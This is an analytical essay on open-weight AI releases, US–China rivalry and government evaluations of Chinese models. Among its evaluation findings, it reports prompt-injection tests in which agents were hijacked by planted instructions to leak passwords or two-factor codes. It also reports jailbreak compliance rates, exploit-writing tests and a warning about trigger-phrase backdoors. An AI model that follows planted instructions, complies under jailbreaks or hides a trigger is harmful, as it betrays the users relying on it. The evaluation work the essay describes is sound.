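### The American decision to wait

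In his 2023 order on AI, President Biden asked the Commerce Department what to do about open weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) answered in July 2024 with *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The report found too little evidence either to justify restrictions at that time or to rule them out for later models. It advised the government to collect evidence, judge it against thresholds and be ready to restrict particular models if the evidence warranted it. NTIA wanted officials to consider marginal risk, meaning the risk an open-weight model adds compared with closed models and other existing tools.

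This was sensible advice about the models of 2024, which were not very good at hacking. But it was easy to miss that an American restriction could become less effective during the wait. In July 2024 the best open-weight model was American, so a restriction could have kept the most capable weights out of circulation for some time, but six months later it could not have.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the American response

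In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* calls it the first really capable open reasoning model and puts it four months behind OpenAI's first. Knight (2025), in *Why U.S. Leadership in AI Necessitates Global Collaboration*, attributes the excitement about R1 partly to its efficiency and partly to the fact that anyone could use it free. DeepSeek's app soon became the most popular in Apple's store in the United States and 51 other countries.

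The US government went from tolerating open weights to promoting them. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration argued that open models could become global standards and called for leading open models "founded on American values". It left developers to decide whether to release each model's weights.

OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b two weeks later. The model scored 141 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, compared with 146 for a Qwen model that Alibaba published in July, though the margins of error overlap. OpenAI's closed GPT-5, which came out the same week, scored 150. Meta kept Muse Spark, its main model of April 2026, closed and published weights only for a smaller one. American companies have an obvious reason to keep their best models closed, since they earn their money by selling access to them.

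### Kimi K3 and Xi Jinping's speech

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Within a day, it had displaced Anthropic's most advanced model at the top of a widely watched ranking for web page coding, a first for a Chinese model, according to The Wire China. *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* (Chang, 2026) reports that Moonshot published the weights on 27 July. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open-weight model.

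Moonshot gave idealistic reasons for publishing. In Global Times' *China’s Moonshot AI open-sources key infrastructure technologies behind Kimi K3*, the company argues that a technology as far-reaching as human-level AI develops best in a broad, open ecosystem. It may also have had a practical reason. Demand for K3 was so high that Moonshot had stopped taking new consumer subscriptions, and customers who download the weights can run the model on their own chips.

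The day after the announcement, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai to seize a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) disagrees with the many people who took this as a decision to keep publishing model weights whatever the risk. He points out that Xi's next point was about making AI secure and controllable, and that Chinese leaders have paired development with security since 2014. He thinks Beijing has not yet settled how to balance the two.

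### Signs that China may publish less

Chinese officials already had doubts before the speech. The Commerce Ministry had spent a month discussing limits on foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models*. Huang and Li report in *China Weighs Limits on the AI Models American Companies Love* that officials feared adversaries could turn shared technology against China. Officials were considering stricter reviews that might require a laboratory to delay a release or restrict foreign access.

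In October the ministry published its draft export controls. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a developer would need a licence to export the weights of a model that passed any of three thresholds: 10^26 training operations, two trillion weights, or a place in the world's top ten on some public measure. No Chinese model had reached the first threshold, but four, including Kimi K3, had passed the second. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* describes a narrower rule, which would apply only if the developer had also trained the model on "important data", meaning data that might endanger national security or public order if leaked.

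The draft may not stop much publication. It exempts weights that are already public, which gives developers a reason to publish new models before it becomes law. The government has also promised automatic licences for exports of open-source technology. In early December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the controls as a proposal. Exporters already have to register, but the ministry hasn't settled which activities count, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

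Some companies have become more careful anyway. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of their newest models. Z.ai ran security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published GLM-5.3 in August. The companies' motives aren't clear. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* notes that Alibaba had already kept its best model closed in the spring, apparently for business reasons.

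Leaving material about cyberattacks out of the training data is a better safeguard for open weights than teaching a model to refuse, because removing the refusals doesn't give the model skills it never learned. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that the method is a good compromise but not perfect. A determined user could still train the model on such material later, though that takes data and skill.

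If the controls become law, Beijing will require a licence for something that Washington and Brussels leave to companies.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, published in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 when it came out in November 2025, so people who could use only open weights waited at least five months for roughly that level of ability.

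For a regulator worried about attacks on hospitals, hacking ability matters more than general ability. AISI gave models 70 short tasks in skills such as finding software flaws. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, published in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from that February. AISI also tested longer attacks on simulated networks, including one of 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in these attacks as a closed model from November 2025. The simulated networks had no defenders, and AISI treats the results on them as weaker evidence because there were fewer networks than short tasks.

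In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found a similar lag for GLM-5.3 on its own index of hacking ability.

| Source and date | Ability | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, models published January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

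Open-weight models' lag behind closed models in hacking can fairly be put at about half a year. It is less certain that the lag is shrinking, because the estimates come from different tests and each depends on one or two recent models. AISI also warns that two closed models released in April 2026 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen, and that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat them. Kimi K3 had not done so by July. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that a British test found its hacking ability far behind the frontier.

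Price matters as well as ability. One run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which didn't get as far. But an attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one run with Anthropic's models, and may do fairly well that way.

### The risk that one release adds

Marginal risk is the probability of harm if a developer publishes a model, minus the probability of harm if it doesn't:

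marginal risk = P(harm with release) − P(harm without release)

Suppose an American company is deciding whether to publish its best model, which would add a 0.4% chance of serious misuse each month, and a foreign developer will publish an equal model in four months. Attackers would have the same capabilities after that anyway, so the American release adds about 4 × 0.4% = 1.6% to the total risk. If the danger lies in hacking and the equal model is seven months away, the release adds about 2.8%.

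Nobody can measure the 0.4%, but there is evidence that the true figure isn't zero. Ding and Anderson report that researchers at the security company CrowdStrike found hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. Marginal risk depends on how many of those attacks would have happened without the model, which this finding doesn't establish.

People who say "they'll publish it anyway" tend to forget that a short lag reduces the benefits of a release as well as its dangers. If an equal foreign model is four months away, publication gives a researcher in Jakarta only four extra months with a free model.

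A more serious flaw is that the foreign developer can do the same calculation and assume that the American release will happen anyway. Suppose both companies have equally capable models ready this week. Each expects the other to publish, so each concludes that its own release adds no risk, and both publish. The world then bears the full risk of 0.4% a month for as long as the model is useful to attackers. Over five years that comes to 1 − 0.996^60, or about 21%, even though each company can truthfully say that its own release added almost none of it.

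A better calculation would include the chance that one developer's restraint leads others to hold back too. Suppose there is a 10% chance that if the American company keeps its model closed, everyone else will do the same for five years. Publishing then adds 1.6% in nine cases out of ten and about 21% in the tenth, which averages roughly 3.6%. Even this small chance that others will follow more than doubles the risk the company should count. The chance would be higher if the two governments had agreed on a limit and could check that it was being kept.

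Another option is for developers to compare a new model only with models that are already public, not with expected releases, and to publish nothing more dangerous. If every developer did so, the most dangerous public model would stay as dangerous as it is now. Comparing new models with expected releases lets developers use each release to justify the next.

### The unilateralist's curse

The argument so far assumes that developers know how dangerous their models are. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg examined what happens when they don't, in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In one of their examples, a group of scientists accidentally creates an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think it too risky to publish the discovery, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

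The same thing can happen with weights. Suppose five developers each have a model that is too dangerous to publish. Each tests its model independently and has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. The chance that all five get it right is 0.9^5, or 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one publishes. With ten developers, it would be 65%. This can happen even if no developer is reckless, because the most optimistic one decides whether a dangerous model is published.

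Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that people in this position should give weight to what the others think. They could share their evidence before deciding, or go along with the majority. If three of the five developers had to judge the model safe before anyone published it, the chance of a mistaken release would fall from 41% to just under 1%. This is an argument for the coalition of democracies that Amodei proposes, whose members could compare test results and agree not to publish until most of them judged the model safe.

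This calculation assumes that the developers' errors are independent. If all five relied on the same faulty test, they would make the same mistakes, and the chance of a mistaken release would be 10% with or without a vote. The members of a coalition would therefore need to use different tests.

Differences in values create another problem. Suppose all five developers correctly estimate that a model has a 2% chance of helping someone cause a blackout abroad. Four think this risk is too high, but the fifth answers to a government that cares little about blackouts abroad, so it will publish. Better tests wouldn't change its decision, because its estimate is already correct. It will make the same choice with the next model, so the chance of release is close to 100% rather than 10%.

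Averaging governments' views can't remove the disagreement either. The average of five slightly wrong thermometers is likely to be closer to a room's true temperature, but the average of the temperatures five people want is a compromise that might satisfy none of them. A government that wants a model to refuse to criticize its rulers has a different preference from other governments, not a less accurate measurement of the same thing. Governments could still set a rule by voting, but the losers would have no reason to think it more accurate than their own view.

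It is easy to exaggerate how often this happens. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, warned at an event in Hong Kong that models' hacking abilities, and soon their biological ones, would become capable of real harm. An engineer at Anthropic could have given the same warning. Meta and Anthropic work under the same government but have made opposite choices about publishing weights. Much of the disagreement about cyberattacks and pathogens is probably about facts, and sharing test results with Chinese developers could reduce it.

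### Why democracies might publish

Chinese laboratories now supply nearly all the up-to-date open-weight models. Mo and Wu (2026) report in *Moonshot AI releases world's largest open-weight model by parameter count* that China's industry ministry counts more than 10 billion downloads of these models. Automated systems may download the same model repeatedly, so this figure doesn't show how many people use them, but American companies have been switching to Chinese models. Huang and Li report that DeepSeek's share of AI use on the platform of the start-up Vercel rose from 1% in April 2026 to 23% in June.

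Knight, a former adviser at the US government's AI safety institute, warns that a developer can train a model to act against its user when a particular phrase appears, and that someone who downloads the weights may never find out. She also thinks the political slant required by Chinese law is hard to train away. She therefore wants Washington to encourage American companies to publish more model weights. Her argument is strongest for hospitals and local governments, which might otherwise build important systems on a model they can't inspect properly.

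In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) argues on safety grounds that the US government should promise tens of billions of dollars to companies that deliver open-weight models meeting set standards of safety and performance. American researchers could use the country's large share of the world's computing power to develop safeguards that users can't easily remove. They could then share the methods with China, as the United States shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. Hedlin also expects Beijing to take an American proposal for limits on open weights more seriously if American developers would lose something under them too.

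A safer American model would help honest users but wouldn't stop an attacker, who can choose whichever model has the weakest safeguards. Hedlin's plan would reduce misuse only if Chinese developers also adopted the methods, which is possible given what Tencent and Moonshot have already done. Publishing America's best models would also hand them to Chinese companies and the Chinese army, and use up the lead that Amodei wants to use for testing. America could compete with Chinese open weights without doing so. An American model as good as GLM-5.3 and no better at hacking would give the start-up in Lagos an alternative and add very little risk.

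### Why they might hold the most dangerous models back

The case for restraint is mainly that publication is permanent and that delay gives defenders time. A government that keeps a model closed can still allow publication later, but it cannot undo publication. AISI argues that defenders with access to the best closed models can use the delay to prepare before attackers get the same abilities without the safeguards. Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview gave some defenders this chance, and their preparation helps even if a Chinese developer publishes an equally capable model six months later.

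Those months only help organisations that use them to update their software. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 and needed a single click from the victim. People remain exposed until they install a fix, even if it has already been written. A hospital that updates its computers once a year would gain much less from a six-month delay than a bank that updates them every week.

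If an American company keeps its model closed, the company and its government also choose which organisations may use it for defence, and they will probably think first of American ones. This power is more valuable with a more capable model, and harder to justify to people who had no vote on how it is used.

### What weaker states want from open weights

Countries that build no frontier models have a different concern, which is that another government could cut off their access. Washington temporarily took an Anthropic model offline worldwide in June 2026, and Beijing now has a draft law that could limit access to Chinese models. Thorbecke points out in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that start-ups and research institutes around the world turned to Chinese open weights as an alternative to Silicon Valley. She doesn't think Beijing is cutting off the supply now, but it has made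 clear that it can. Shivam describes the same uncertainty among Indian businesses that use models from DeepSeek and Alibaba.

Downloaded weights give countries that rely on foreign AI models some protection against losing access. If an Indian hospital runs a Qwen model on its own computers, neither the US nor the Chinese government can switch it off. But they can't switch off an attacker's copy either, so this independence comes with a risk of misuse.

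The protection is incomplete because the hospital will need better models later, and someone in the United States or China will decide whether to publish them. The hospital also needs hardware. Even at half a byte per weight, Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of about 18 Nvidia H100 chips. But in 2025 Epoch AI found that models able to run on an ordinary consumer graphics chip matched the frontier within a year or less.

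The countries that gain the most independence from open weights are often the ones with the weakest defences against attacks. Kenya, for example, has good reason to want nearly all models published and a few very dangerous ones held back, but only if Kenyan defenders can use those few while they are closed. Without that early access, a hospital in Nairobi would get these models on the same day as its attackers.

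## The US government's tests of DeepSeek and China's own safety rules

A government that wants developers to hold back only their most dangerous models has to identify those models. Its testers will often judge a rival country's models by their own government's idea of harm. The United States began publishing tests of Chinese models in 2025, when China had already spent two years writing its own rules about what makes a model safe.

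### How CAISI tested DeepSeek

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models for the US government. In September 2025 it published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models (R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes 19 benchmarks, including private ones that CAISI built with universities and other federal agencies. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights locally instead of using the company's online service.

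The best American model beat V3.1, DeepSeek's best, on almost all of the 13 benchmarks that measured performance, and solved over 20% more of the software engineering and hacking tasks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that GPT-5-mini did about as well as V3.1 and cost 35% less on average.

CAISI also tested how easily an outsider could hijack an agent, a model that uses tools to carry out tasks, by planting malicious instructions in data the agent will read. For example, a supplier's email to a hospital's assistant might contain a hidden instruction to forward the staff's passwords. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents running on American frontier models. In one simulated attack, Ticong reports, the older R1 tried to send out two-factor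 login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models.

In the most quoted result, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's training to refuse. The American reference models responded to 8%. Anthropic used these figures in its May paper as evidence that Chinese developers take less care.

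An attacker also needs a model that is good at hacking. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, R1-0528 solved 35.5% and GPT-5 solved 73.5%, according to CAISI. If the jailbreak results carried over to these challenges, R1-0528 would comply and succeed about 0.94 × 0.355 = 33% of the time, and GPT-5 about 0.08 × 0.735 = 6%. DeepSeek's model would still be more useful to the attacker, but by a factor of less than six, compared with about twelve for compliance alone. This is a rough estimate, because the 8% is a figure for the American models together and a model may refuse a hacking challenge more or less often than an openly malicious request.

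Finally, CAISI asked the models 190 politically sensitive questions, iHLS reports. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" narratives of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) as the American ones did. Such narratives still appeared in a small share of answers, which Ticong puts at 5% for V3.1 in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models.

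### Which findings depend on political values

A hospital that lets R1-0528 read its email can lose its passwords to hijacking as easily in Shanghai as in Chicago. The Chinese government has as much reason as the American one to worry about this, and probably more, since more Chinese hospitals use DeepSeek. Both governments also have reason to worry about the jailbreak result, because the requests included help with phishing and malware, which are crimes in both countries.

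The results on performance and price concern commercial competition more than danger. NIST lists DeepSeek's weaker hacking results as a shortcoming, alongside its poor security, even though a model that is worse at hacking is safer in that respect. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick went further, calling the report an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and saying it showed that "American AI dominates".

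The political test judges both whether an answer is false and whether it matches the party's position. Whether soldiers killed protesters in Beijing in June 1989 is a question of fact, and a model that denies it gives a journalist in any country false information. Whether Taiwan belongs to China is partly a question of law and politics. When the German broadcaster DW asked DeepSeek in Chinese whether Taiwan is a sovereign state, it answered that Taiwan has always been an inseparable part of China. An American tester would count that answer as propaganda, while a Chinese regulator would count the opposite answer as a threat to national unity.

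American officials also had political aims. CAISI ran the test under President Trump's AI Action Plan, which required it to check Chinese models for censorship and agreement with CCP talking points. The plan also required NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its general guide to AI risks. CAISI looked only for CCP narratives, although American models have political leanings too. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) cites research by Potter and colleagues, who found that English-language models favoured the Democratic Party and that five exchanges with one could shift undecided voters' preferences by nearly four percentage points.

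In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Eric Hartford, who develops open models, objects that the government turned ordinary weaknesses into a security scare. He points out that CAISI reported no backdoors, malicious code or theft of data in DeepSeek's models. The distinction matters because a model that is easy to trick needs better engineering, whereas a ban is warranted for one built to harm its users. But testers can easily miss the kind of hidden trigger Knight warns about, so the lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring.

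### What later tests found

CAISI has since tested more Chinese models, once with Britain's AI Security Institute. Their joint study, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, appeared four days before Moonshot AI planned to publish the model's weights.

| Published | Model | Testers | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | CAISI | Agreed with about 26% of CCP talking points in Chinese and 7% in English |
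| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | About eight months behind the American frontier, but cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Resisted every public hijacking attack, but refused no request to develop an exploit |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI | Reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models |

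The results for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 suggest that DeepSeek's weak security was not a permanent feature of Chinese models. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers used the most effective of 31 public hijacking attacks for each situation, and none succeeded. They then had software search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed American ones. It also refused most of 30 malicious requests about hacking, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks.

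GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models. It also never refused in ten tasks that asked it to turn a software flaw into a working attack. Ten tasks is a small sample, since a model that refused a quarter of such tasks would still have a 6% chance (0.75^10) of refusing none of the ten. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting such work either, and in one of ten attempts it completed an entire simulated attack on a company network.

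In an earlier jailbreak test, an American open-weight model did almost as badly as DeepSeek-R1. Researchers at Cisco, an American network company, tried 50 harmful prompts on several models in January 2025. All of them worked on DeepSeek-R1, 96% worked on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and 26% worked on OpenAI's o1-preview. Each developer's choices about safety training seem to have mattered more than its country.

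### Whether others have repeated the results

Other evaluators' results largely agree with CAISI's estimates of ability. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, and UK AISI reached the same conclusion with its own tasks. CAISI's estimate that Chinese models trail by about eight months is also close to Epoch AI's average of seven. But The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* disputes CAISI's view that the gap is widening, because Artificial Analysis's index shows a fairly steady gap.

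Even the same testers can get different results. CAISI's July report gives GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, a public test of how well a model turns software flaws into attacks. The joint study later that month gives it 24%. A difference this small would change a decision only if a legal limit fell between the two scores.

The jailbreak results have some independent support. Cisco tested DeepSeek before CAISI did, and the American security company Promptfoo also found it vulnerable to jailbreaks in January 2025, according to The Washington Times (2025). Neither company tested R1-0528, which didn't exist yet. Nobody outside CAISI can repeat its hijacking test exactly, because CAISI keeps the benchmark private. This stops developers from training a model on the questions, but it also prevents DeepSeek from checking whether the questions were fair.

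Several groups have confirmed that Chinese models repeat official messages, but they disagree about when this happens. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment* asked models about human rights, opposition and minorities in other countries. Kimi switched to CCP messaging in about a third of its answers on sensitive topics, and DeepSeek in about a quarter. Some of these answers never mentioned the country in the question, so a user who asks about Kenyan politics could get an answer about China.

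The effect of language is less clear. Kimi K2 Thinking was much more censored in Chinese than in English. But *Controlling information in the age of AI* tested three Chinese chatbots with over 100 prompts and found that answers in English, French and Japanese were almost identical to those in Mandarin. An audit described by CEPA found that DeepSeek's answers about the war in Ukraine were largely accurate in English and Ukrainian, but several in Russian endorsed the Kremlin's claims. These groups tested different models, asked different questions and counted different things as propaganda, which may explain much of the disagreement. CAISI also changed its questions between the DeepSeek and Kimi tests and warns readers not to compare the scores.

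### What a rival government's test can establish

A rival can prove that a model has a weakness, because others can check the finding without trusting the rival's motives. If CAISI publishes a prompt that makes a DeepSeek model write malware, a researcher in Brazil or China can download the weights and try the same prompt. Proving that a model is safe is much harder for anyone, because the next tester may find a prompt that earlier testers missed.

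Comparisons between models require more trust, since the tester chooses which models to compare and under what conditions. In the GLM-5.2 study, CAISI ran the American closed models with the filters their customers get, and the Chinese models without any added filters. This fairly represented what someone would get by running the weights on their own computer, but it was a less fair test of how carefully the two companies had trained their models. The DeepSeek study also included gpt-oss, an American open-weight model. A separate jailbreak score for gpt-oss would be better evidence about DeepSeek's training than an average that includes closed models.

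CAISI made bias less likely in its DeepSeek V4 Pro test by choosing its benchmarks before it saw the results. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, the model was roughly level with American models released two months earlier, while on CAISI's it was level with GPT-5, released eight months earlier. CAISI also reported that V4 Pro was usually cheaper to use than its American counterpart, which is probably not the result Lutnick wanted.

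Chinese testers cannot examine American models as thoroughly. CAISI can download DeepSeek's weights, but a Chinese tester can only query GPT-5 through OpenAI's servers, if the company allows it. Anthropic refuses to serve Chinese-owned firms. American developers that keep their weights closed can therefore hide their models' faults more easily than DeepSeek can.

### What Chinese rules require

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023. They require companies to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion of state power, damages the country's image or undermines national unity and social stability. They also forbid content that promotes terrorism, ethnic hatred or obscenity. A company whose service could influence public opinion has to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The Measures exempt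 developers who don't offer a service to the public in mainland China.

TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024, turned this into a test. It lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of core socialist values (eight), discrimination (nine), commercial violations (five), violations of other people's rights (seven), and failure to meet the needs of specialised services such as medical ones (two). A company must write at least 2,000 test questions, including at least 50 for each risk in the first two groups. Testers sample at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.

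That rule allows up to 100 bad answers in 1,000. If a company wrote 50 questions on one risk, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them, and the model could get them all wrong and still pass.

The document also places some limits on censorship. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions but no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones, which must include questions about China's political system and history. Developers still have good reason to avoid these topics. DeepSeek refused about 85% of the 1,156 sensitive questions Promptfoo asked it.

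The 31 risks do not include cyberattacks, biological weapons or models that escape control. The document separately tells companies to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves, write malware or help make biological or chemical weapons, but it sets no test questions or pass marks for these dangers. A model could therefore pass China's detailed test of political speech and still be dangerous in ways that worry the Chinese government. China Media Project's *Guided Intelligence* warns of both external propaganda and easy access to dangerous information in Chinese models.

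DeepSeek evidently had more success training R1-0528 in what to say about political topics such as the South China Sea than in training it not to help criminals. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) cites data showing that R1-0528 was the most strictly controlled model DeepSeek had released, and CAISI called it the most censored Chinese model it had tested. Yet a common jailbreak could make it help with nearly any malicious request.

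The standards committee's AI Safety Governance Framework gives more attention to extreme dangers. The first version, from September 2024, warned that AI could make it easier for untrained people to obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It did not rule out that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The second version, a year later, added the risk that criminals could use open-source models to build malicious ones, and called for measures to keep AI under human control. The framework is not legally binding. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to monitoring and assessing AI risks but does not specify how developers should test for loss of control.

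### What Chinese laboratories publish

Anthropic says that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and that none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. Anthropic competes with these companies, and its count leaves out any tests whose results they kept private. Still, Z.ai's own results for GLM-5.2 didn't cover hacking ability, hijacking or safeguards, so outsiders had to assess these themselves.

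DeepSeek reported safety tests of R1 in a paper published in *Nature* in September 2025. It rated the model without filters as moderately safe, about level with an early version of GPT-4o, and said that the filters on its own service made it considerably safer. DeepSeek has published less about its training data. According to statements collected in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, it obtains licensed data through legal agreements and trained V3's base model on web pages and e-books. This is of little help to a regulator who wants to know whether the training data included a manual on growing pathogens.

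Some Chinese researchers do test for extreme dangers. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published tests of Chinese and American models for seven such dangers, including cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. It sorted the results into green, yellow and red zones and put no model in the red zone, but it couldn't rule out that most belonged in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, had signed voluntary commitments to test their models for safety. These resemble the commitments American companies made, some of which California later turned into law.

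### The lists side by side

Neither side has a single list of risks. This table compares the main texts from the United States, the EU and China.

| Risk | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | SB 53 | Code of Practice | Framework, and a warning in TC260-003 |
| Biological and chemical weapons | SB 53 | Code of Practice | Framework, and a warning in TC260-003 |
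| Loss of control | SB 53 | Code of Practice | Framework, and a warning in TC260-003 |
| Discrimination | Not in SB 53 | AI Act, for uses such as hiring | Nine of the 31 risks in TC260-003 |
| Political speech | CAISI measures agreement with CCP narratives | Code of Practice covers large-scale manipulation | Measures forbid speech against the party's core positions |
| Social stability | Not in SB 53 | No general rule | Measures forbid content that undermines it |
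| Surveillance by the state | Not in SB 53 | AI Act restricts some police uses but exempts national security | None of the texts restricts the security agencies |

The overlap is largest for the dangers that could kill the most people. European and Chinese rules both address discrimination, although the Chinese government's treatment of the Uyghurs in Xinjiang makes its commitment hard to believe.

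The US and Chinese governments conflict directly over political speech, because China treats blocking politically sensitive content as a safeguard and the US treats it as a defect. In September 2025 Huawei and Zhejiang University presented DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a version of R1 that they had trained to be safer. Reuters reported that Huawei claimed nearly 100% success in blocking common harmful content, which included politically sensitive content as well as toxic speech and incitement to crime. Success fell to 40% when users disguised a request, for example as role-play. If CAISI tested this model, the model might do better than R1 on malicious requests and worse on political ones, because it was trained to block both.

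The main problem with the lists on surveillance is what they omit. The Chinese rules protect personal data from companies but not from the Ministry of State Security. SB 53 excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and the AI Act exempts systems used only for national security. A model that identifies protesters from photographs could pass every test in the table, and the governments that write the tests are its likely customers.

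### Common tests without common values

Governments that fear the same threat should be able to measure it together, even if their political values differ. This is largely true for hacking. ExploitBench tests models on 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and records how far each model gets towards taking over the program. The best American models gained full control in 20 of 41 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. An engineer in Beijing can check these results by running the same code, without sharing American political values.

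Biological weapons are harder to test for. The questions have to stay secret, because a good list of them would show a terrorist what to ask. The United States might also hesitate to show China which experiments it considers most dangerous. CAISI's biology test measures whether a model complies and how detailed its answer is, but not whether the answer is correct. A model that gives detailed but wrong instructions could therefore score as more dangerous than one that gives a short, correct hint. Tests for loss of control are even less settled, because researchers don't agree on how to provoke behaviour that a model might hide.

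Even an agreed measurement leaves the decision open. Let p be the chance that a release causes a serious attack, H the harm at home, A the harm abroad and B the benefit of publishing. A government that counts harm to foreigners at a fraction w of harm to its own citizens would hold the model back if

p × (H + wA) > B

Suppose both sides' tests put p at 2%, and they agree that H is 20, A is 200 and B is 1. A government that counts everyone equally gets 0.02 × 220 = 4.4, which is more than B, so it holds the model back. One that ignores foreigners gets 0.02 × 20 = 0.4, which is less than B, so it allows publication. The tests estimate p and perhaps provide some evidence about H and A, but they don't measure w, the weight a government gives to foreigners, which can be low in a democracy too.

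Common tests are still worth having because they narrow the argument. Two governments that agree on p can argue openly about whose hospitals count. The tests would be better if they left out political speech. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 has no section on CCP narratives, and a Chinese official would find it easier to accept as a technical document than the DeepSeek report with Lutnick's comments attached.

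### Whether tests need courts and a free press

Sceptics reply that no one should trust a Chinese safety test, because China has no independent courts, press or auditors to expose a false one. China's regulators publish the names of registered AI services but not their test results. If a Chinese company found that its model could help make a pathogen, and officials kept this quiet, a Chinese newspaper probably could not report it. American newspapers could report such a finding about an American company, and the European Commission has admitted learning of some AI incidents from the press.

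The objection is strong when outsiders must take a company's or government's word, for example about what happened in a private test or whether the developer submitted the same model that it later sold. It is much weaker when they can repeat the test. DeepSeek's weights are public, so outsiders can check whether a jailbreak works without trusting DeepSeek, the Chinese government or CAISI. The Decoder could similarly question CAISI's finding of a widening gap because another organisation had measured the same models.

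American institutions don't make CAISI independent either. It answers to a commerce secretary who wants American companies to win, and no court is likely to review how it chose its questions. A free press helps mainly by letting critics such as Hartford point this out publicly. A test by Brazil or India, which have less at stake, would add more to CAISI's credibility than another of its own tests.

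Public weights therefore let outsiders make some of the checks that courts and auditors would make, but only while companies publish them. Alibaba already withholds the weights of its latest flagship model. Foreign testers can use such a model only through the company's servers, and the company can change the model between tests or block the testers' accounts.

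## Controls on chips and on access to models

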